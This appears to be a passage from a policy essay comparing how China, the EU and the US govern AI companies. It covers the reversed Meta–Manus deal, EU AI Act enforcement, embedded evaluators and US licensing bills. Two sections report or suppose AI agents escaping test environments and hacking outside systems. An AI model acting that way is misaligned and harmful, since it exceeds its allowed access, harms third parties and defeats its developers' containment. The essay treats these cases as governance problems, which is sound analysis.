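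New rules can also end a product. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created agents from their chatbots shortly before rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026. But both companies could know the date in advance.

The 2023 rules apply only to models that companies offer to the public in China. A start-up that sold only to foreigners, such as Manus, could largely ignore them.

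### A company that moved to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks, such as screening job applications, without step-by-step instructions. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed the early version, and the product launched in March 2025. That summer the business moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees and was earning more than $100 million a year. On 29 December it announced that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was buying it. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

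On 27 April 2026, the office that reviews foreign investment for China's economic planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order was a single sentence without an explanation. China had never before reversed a completed purchase under its foreign investment review rules, which date from 2021.

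Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots jurisdiction in the Meta Manus transaction*, written from the perspective of a Chinese disputes lawyer, tries to reconstruct the legal argument behind the order. Chinese law covers foreign investment made in China "directly or indirectly". The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any company, which suggests officials treated the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale as one continuous matter. On that reading, Meta had indirectly bought a Chinese business. The order does not specify how strong a connection to China has to be before this reasoning applies.

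Officials seem to have chosen the law that placed the fewest requirements on them. O'Melveny points out that China's competition authority could also have investigated the sale, but it would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons. A security review requires no published reasons, and by law neither a higher authority nor a court may reconsider the result.

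Chambers doubts that the order came without warning. The rules let the parties consult officials in advance, change their plans during the review or accept conditions, so a prohibition probably means that talks failed. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, describes three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, or about five months in total. A company can bargain a lot in that time, but from a weak position, because officials can prohibit the deal if the talks fail.

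Trivium China (2026), a research firm, asked what Beijing could do if the parties ignored the order. Beijing had some leverage over the people involved. In March, officials had reportedly told Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, not to leave China. Accounts differ on whether this was a formal ban or only advice, though the difference may have mattered little to the two men. Meta was also exposed, because it reported about $18 billion of revenue from China in 2024, 11% of its total, mostly from Chinese businesses that advertise to customers abroad. Nobody has shown that Beijing threatened this income, but Meta was very likely aware of the risk.

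Meta complied and shut Manus out of its internal data at the start of June (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August, Manus told its users that it would become independent again and would have to delete some of the work they had created since the sale. They had until 24 August to save it (Stanciuc, 2026, *China would not let Meta keep Manus*). By early September, the founders were running an independent company.

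A person close to the deal told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that Manus's earlier investors had already profited from the sale to Meta, and that some of them, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, raised money again to buy Meta's shares in Manus (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, 2026). In October, investors put in more than $500 million of new money at a valuation of $4 billion. Manus's owners are now mainly Chinese, and Xiao and Ji can travel again.

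### Can an AI company leave China?

Tesla escaped Delaware's corporate law by filing papers in Texas, but Beijing could still reverse the sale of Manus after the company had moved its registration, headquarters and most of its staff out of China. China based its claim on the origin of the technology, and its power over the company probably came from its power over the founders. Founders can stay abroad for good, but they may have parents, property or former colleagues in China, and restructuring a company doesn't change where its engineers wrote the first version of a product.

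A company that still has operations in China may find it easier to sell the rest of its business. In the autumn of 2026, Chinese authorities stopped the Japanese company SoftBank from buying the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss firm, because the sale included operations in China. Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reports that the two companies were considering leaving those operations out. Manus could not do the same because it had already closed its Chinese operations.

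The founders mainly lost the choice of whom to sell to. Manus is still based in Singapore, with offices in Japan and San Francisco and the same chief executive. Excluding the new money, its October valuation was about $3.5 billion, well above what Meta is thought to have paid, though some of the increase presumably reflects investors' general enthusiasm for AI. But Manus is also becoming more Chinese again. All 17 of the jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing, and it is preparing a product for the Chinese market, where the content rules will apply.

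AI companies may still be able to leave China, despite one reversed sale. A company might succeed without attracting attention if it moved before it had anything valuable, or if its founders never went back. Beijing has since put more of its policy in writing, so founders can read the rules before they move. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) describes rules on investing abroad that officials announced less than two months after the Manus order and that took effect on 1 July.

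The United States made a similar claim on a Chinese company when it forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance now owns less than 20%. As Chambers notes, however, a congressional committee published the reasons for the law that required this, and TikTok could challenge the law all the way to the Supreme Court. The Court ruled unanimously against TikTok in January 2025.

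### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft list of technologies that companies could not export freely. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict the export of 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

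A Chinese laboratory that used a restricted technique in its model would need a licence to install the model on a hospital's computers in Brazil. The controls would not apply if the model stayed on the laboratory's own computers and the hospital used it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is also exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

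Under the Chinese draft's exemption for remote use, using a model from abroad would clearly not count as an export, a question the American order against Anthropic left open. If officials keep to the text, a Chinese laboratory would be more secure on this point than Anthropic was. China also has a commercial reason to be lenient, since its laboratories have won many of their foreign users with open models and cheap remote access.

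Companies could comment on the draft until 15 November, but part of the control, a requirement to register exports of the listed technologies, took effect before their comments could change it.

The draft would probably not have affected Manus's ordinary sales, because customers used the product online, but it might have affected the transfer of source code and technical knowledge to Meta. The existing list did little to restrict such a transfer. Chambers finds that the list's entry on speech technology and AI interfaces covers only those designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages.

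### When the police are the customer

The Chinese state also makes some AI companies stronger by buying from them. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, before chatbots arrived, with records of almost three million government purchases. In the quarter after unrest, local authorities bought significantly more facial recognition, along with the high-resolution cameras it needs.

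Something else, such as a local economic crisis, might raise both unrest and police spending. Beraja and colleagues therefore also looked at just the unrest that weather could explain, since people protest less in bad weather and weather has no obvious direct effect on police budgets. They used weather again to test whether the cameras worked. Weather that usually brought people onto the streets produced less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. This evidence is indirect, because those places may also have hired more police officers.

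The companies also gained. In the two years after winning a police contract, a firm produced about 49% more software products than before, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. One likely reason is that the contracts gave firms access to huge amounts of surveillance video, which they could use to train software for other buyers. Firms without contracts did not measurably suffer.

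A frontier AI company would probably gain less from such a contract. Footage of faces is much less useful to a chatbot developer than to a facial-recognition firm, and censorship also burdens the chatbot developer. The study is still good evidence that political control doesn't always hold back innovation. It can make the firms that supply the means of control more capable and give them a reason to develop what the police want next.

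### The EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025, the Act has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. These models can perform a wide range of tasks. Their providers must document how they built the model, give other businesses the information they need to build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is especially capable.

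The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training text

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the units of text, called tokens, are roughly short words. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so it is over the line. One with 10 billion parameters and the same text needs 9 × 10²³ and is far below it. A company can work this out before it starts training.

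Developers of models above the line also have to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta publicly refused. Refusing was legal, but Meta still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.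 The fixed sum is higher for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30% of its turnover.

### An escape from the laboratory

Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

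Some lawyers think such testing is outside the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). They have a good argument, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research before release.

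The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but this exclusion fits poorly when an agent escapes and hacks somebody's computer. Although the agent is acting in the real world, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. The Commission has a stronger argument under the duties for systemic-risk models, which cover risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. Its guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run. On this view, a company that sells a model is also responsible for what happened while the company was building it.

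The answer may depend on which models escaped. If a model was already on sale, the company would struggle to invoke the research exemption. If the company never intended to sell the model, the Commission has a much weaker case, even though the owner of a hacked computer suffers the same harm. China's 2023 rules have a similar gap because they also depend on whether a company offers its service to the public. Both laws therefore do least to limit a company's unreleased models, which may be its most capable ones.

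### What a company can contest

Companies have more options in the EU than in China because they can release most models in the EU without permission. They can also choose not to release a model there, as Meta did in 2024 with one that could interpret images, calling EU regulation unpredictable. A Chinese company that depends on customers at home can hardly withhold its models from China. But a company that serves the Chinese state may get data and contracts that no European authority would offer.

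China and the European Union differ more in how much self-direction they leave companies. The AI Act requires a company to control certain dangers but leaves most of the method to the company, which may also criticise the rules in public, as Meta did. Rules about how companies train models may also bind them outside Europe, through the Brussels effect. Chinese rules influence the purpose of the product, since a company whose model has to promote official values is pursuing one of the state's goals, even if its directors disagree with that goal.

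China's content duties also increase companies' power over their users, because companies must restrict or suspend people who use their services illegally and report them. Companies exercise this power largely on the state's behalf. The European duty to share information with other businesses slightly reduces a developer's power over those businesses, because they can better judge what they are buying.

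The two systems differ most in the security they give companies:

| Decision | What a company can do about it |
|---|---|
| Chinese security review of a foreign purchase | Negotiate beforehand, but not appeal |
| Chinese fine under the rules for AI services | Ask for an administrative review, then sue in a Chinese court |
| EU fine under the AI Act | Answer the Commission's preliminary findings, then sue in the EU's General Court and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law |
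| EU order to restrict or withdraw a model | Sue in the same courts, and ask them to suspend the order in the meantime |

A right to sue does little to protect companies if they are afraid to use it. In China, Alibaba did not contest its 2021 fine. Companies in the EU often sue, and sometimes win. The Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024.

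Intel could recover its money after fifteen years, but a blocked purchase is harder to undo. The Commission prohibited a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, in July 2001, and they abandoned it that October. According to Chambers, the court upheld the prohibition in 2005 but criticised part of the Commission's reasoning. Even if the companies had won completely, the judgment would have come four years after they gave up the merger.

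European regulators can also act without much notice. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks. The authority published its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, so OpenAI knew what it had to change.

Besides going to court, American companies can benefit from their government's pressure on the EU. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, President Trump threatened the same day to retaliate with trade measures. The Commission may have to consider such threats before it fines Anthropic or OpenAI. But having a powerful government at home did not save Meta's purchase of Manus.

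## What setting should powerful AI companies be placed in?

An AI company that faces few limits may gain power over customers, rivals and officials who have no alternative to its models. If the state takes full command of the company, that power passes to whoever controls the state, and they may be harder to restrain than the company was. The main proposals for governing AI companies differ largely in which of these two dangers they guard against.

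### Light rules and lawsuits

One proposal is to let companies build and sell what they like but make them pay for the harm they cause. Companies would keep a wide range of options and most of their control over which to choose. Officials would have no power to block a model, so they could not threaten to do so, and a company sued by a victim could defend itself in open court. In October 2026 a House Democrat published a draft bill to make such lawsuits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

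An AI company might cause more damage than it could pay for. An A-corp with too little capital poses the same problem, but for an AI company even great wealth may not be enough. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for at most a tenth of $10 trillion in damage, so a release that risked that much damage could still be profitable.

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, when insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. It capped liability for an accident at $560 million and promised that the government would pay most of that. Lawsuits alone therefore could not make reactors safe, and the United States also relied on licensing.

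State AI bills shifted from liability towards transparency after the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But liability may still be needed. Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal AI law, argues that liability for severe harm would make companies face consequences for neglecting their other duties. It adds that the blueprint did not do the hardest part, which is turning that principle into a workable legal standard.

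### Regulators that companies choose

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies do most of the regulating. The government would authorise and oversee several of them. An AI company that opted in to one and met its safety standards would receive a certificate protecting it from lawsuits over what customers did with its models. If a criminal used a certified company's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could not recover damages from the company. The protection would presumably not apply if the company's own AI agent broke in during a test, since no customer would have misused the model.

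Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough, and wants different private regulators to try different methods. He also wants them to oversee whole companies instead of particular models. A fixed threshold, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, covers more companies, including smaller ones, as training gets cheaper. Some thresholds would also have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. Overseeing the whole company would cover all its models, including those it uses only internally.

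The danger is that companies would choose lenient regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against regulators competing to be lenient. But the government would have to notice when a private regulator was too lenient, which would take much of the expertise that these regulators were supposed to supply. A company with something to hide could also stay out of the scheme and risk losing in court.

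### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies let private assessors in, though no law required it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had started. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

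OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and to delay publication. The detailed terms vary, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain:

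| Assessor | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the assessor can still tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access like an employee's | Certain sensitive information | Its main conclusions, and whether they depended on removed evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, and anything learned only from staff that OpenAI will not confirm | How removals and refusals limited its conclusions |
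| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | Non-public information, and all results about models used only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how its restrictions affected the conclusions |

The right to disclose removals has already mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR told readers about the removal.

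*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what readers of Anthropic's own documents would have missed. In its public August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than double. In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate of just under two times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

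In September, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff, some of them were friends with employees of AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority whenever it liked. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that it can judge the company independently, despite these ties. The point about authority still stands, because Anthropic can dismiss its assessors, whereas a bank cannot dismiss a supervisor appointed by law.

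The arrangements at OpenAI are weaker. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. A critic quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there is no standard yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it breaks Altman's promise.

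The ban on publishing results about internal models may matter most, because these can be a company's most capable models. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is separate from the management, but nobody outside OpenAI's own institutions will see them.

### Three bills in Congress

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organisations told the Senate in September that such voluntary access reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026). They asked for compulsory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government.

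By early December, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
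| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Every advanced model needs approval | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented the first version in July. That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Like Ball's proposal, it relied on private verifiers. The head of Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, praised the bill in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases and called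 for "a competitive market of independent verifiers".

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, in Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, a kind of harm that Ball's certificate would probably not cover. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities and require people to keep overseeing the work. That would let it ban fully automated AI research, as Hashim and colleagues point out.

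Licensing can stop a dangerous model before it harms anyone. It would leave companies with fewer options, but they could rely on those options more than they can now if licensing replaced unannounced orders with a published test and a decision they could appeal.

But a licensing agency needs enough skilled staff. Suppose five AI companies each release a new model every two months, and one team of evaluators needs a month to test each model. The companies would release 30 models a year, and the team could test 12. The agency would have to hire two more teams, delay more than half of the releases, or approve models it had hardly examined. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the same point about CAISI. It also suggests that, with only about five companies to examine, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by private assessors, an industry that does not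 exist yet.

Companies will also try to shape the law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. Congress has not adopted the draft, so this is not yet regulatory capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

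A more serious worry is that all three bills would give the licensing power to the Commerce Department, which ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 without a published standard. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as it became law, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary might be able to halt models without most of the rules meant to guide that power.

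### A public project

The government could also own the most powerful AI. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, expects that before the end of the decade the American government will take charge of developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). He thinks that private start-ups could not protect such systems from foreign spies, and that the systems would be safer under an elected government's chain of command than under a chief executive. A public project would also have no shareholders pressing it to release a model early, and citizens could share the profits.

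The objection to a government AI project is that it would put the strongest AI systems and the army under the same people, which is the combination that makes an AI-enabled coup easiest. A company inside such a project would make almost none of its own decisions, and its security would depend entirely on the government's plans.

In a milder version, the state owns shares but doesn't give orders. In August 2025 the American government acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel and took no seat on its board. A similar stake in an AI company would give the public part of the gains and let the company choose its own goals. But it would also give officials a financial reason to treat the company leniently, as Parliament may have done with the East India Company.

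### Dividing the power

Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that people are free only when the state is strong enough to protect them from private power, society is strong enough to restrain the state, and neither can dominate the other. They call this balance a narrow corridor, in which state and society keep competing and both become more capable.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government that used AGI to automate surveillance and officials' decisions would depend less on anyone's consent. But if companies and other private groups gained these abilities first, the state might no longer be able to govern them. The paper recommends technical safeguards, institutions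 in which people keep real oversight, and rules that can adapt.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It proposes that each of the four check the others, much as the branches and levels of a federal government do. It does not claim that AI systems are persons, only that they now exercise power. A weakness is that a company can retrain its model or switch it off. Treating the model as a separate actor could also make it easier for the company to avoid blame for what the model does.

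The case for dividing power does not depend on that idea. Suppose three bodies might stop an AI company, and each has a 90% chance of acting if the company is truly dangerous. Each also has a 20% chance of acting against a harmless company that has merely criticised the government. If they decide independently, the results depend on how many have to agree:

| Who can stop the company | Chance of stopping a dangerous company | Chance of stopping a harmless critic |
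|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 90% | 20% |
| Any one of the three | 99.9% | 48.8% |
| Any two of the three | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| All three together | 72.9% | 0.8% |

Requiring two of the three bodies to agree is better than relying on one in both respects, though the numbers are invented. Agreement also takes time, which an emergency may not allow. More importantly, the advantage disappears if one leader appoints all three bodies and they act together.

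The corridor theory is also hard to use for prediction, because we can often tell whether state and society were in balance only from whether freedom survived.

### Three tests

Each arrangement can fail because of the company, because of the government, or because a different kind of government takes over.

| Arrangement | A company hides a danger | A government punishes a critic | A new regime inherits the controls |
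|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | It usually comes out only after harm | Officials have little to threaten with | Works while courts stay independent |
| Private regulators | It may come out if the company has joined a strict one | The company can change regulators or leave | The regime can replace the regulators |
| Licensing | It may come out if the tests cover that model | Officials can delay or refuse approval | The regime gains a veto over every release |
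| Public project | Outsiders can hardly look | Critics on the staff can lose their posts | The regime gains the models themselves |
| Divided power | Several bodies can look | One hostile body is not enough | Works until the regime controls most of them |

#### A company that hides a danger

Suppose a company discovers that an unreleased model can break out of its test environment, and tells nobody. Fear of lawsuits may make this worse, because every internal report about the danger is evidence for a future plaintiff. A licence required only for release would not help either, because the model is unreleased. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use could find the problem.

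Public ownership of AI companies would not remove the temptation to hide dangers from the public. In December 1949, the US government's plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret experiment. People who lived nearby did not learn of it until 1986.

Assessors inside the company have the best chance of noticing such a danger early. As AI takes over more of the work of employees who might once have reported it, assessors could partly replace them as a source of reports. But assessors have to be able to tell someone who can act, so a rule letting them report serious dangers to a regulator or a court without the company's permission would help more than another month of access.

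#### A government that punishes a critic

Officials who control licences can punish a critic without refusing anyone a licence. In 2018 New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups such as the National Rifle Association. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that such coercion would violate the First Amendment. But a year later an appeals court decided that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear in 2018.

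The case also weakens the argument for private regulators. A body that certifies AI companies would need the government's authorisation, so an official could press it to withdraw certification from a critic, much as Vullo allegedly pressed the insurers. Having several competing regulators would make this harder, but they would all need authorisation from the same government.

When a government runs a project itself, the project's critics work for the government, which can shut them out. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, withdrew the security clearance of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission cited his character and associations. The government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

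Legislators can make a licensing law harder to abuse by requiring the regulator to give written reasons for its decisions, allowing quick appeals, and making approval automatic if the regulator does not object to a model in time. Automatic approval stops officials from punishing a company by ignoring its application. But if the agency is short of staff, a dangerous model could be approved because nobody had tested it before the deadline.

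#### A change of regime

Governments often keep the controls their predecessors built. During the banking crisis of 1931, the Weimar government restricted dealings in foreign currency and introduced a tax on wealthy people who emigrated. The Nazis kept both. They used the currency controls to decide which firms could import materials. In 1934 they lowered the tax's threshold from 200,000 marks to 50,000, and they used the tax to take property from Jews fleeing the country.

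An authoritarian government could similarly repurpose government evaluators inside AI companies to monitor the staff's loyalty, as party organisations do in Chinese companies. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that the checks and balances they propose assume a liberal democracy, and most other proposals rely at least on independent courts.

Some parts of this setting would still help after a change of regime. A new regime could forbid further safety reports, but it could not recall those already published abroad. If emergency powers expired after a week or two unless a court renewed them, the regime would inherit less power, though this would help only until it controlled the court. American state prosecutors and judges could still enforce state laws. The EU could still demand information about models sold in Europe, and foreign suppliers could withhold chips. None of this would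 protect a company's founders from the police at home. Officials told Manus's founders, for example, not to leave China.

A democracy that thinks its government might change for the worse therefore has a reason to write laws that make companies disclose a lot but give the government only narrow powers to command them. Disclosure is also risky, because what inspectors know about attacking computer networks would be useful to a bad government. The law can reduce this risk by having inspectors test models on the company's own computers, so that the state never holds a copy. A new regime would then have to seize the models and find enough skilled people willing to run them, although it would need fewer of them as AI learned to do their work.
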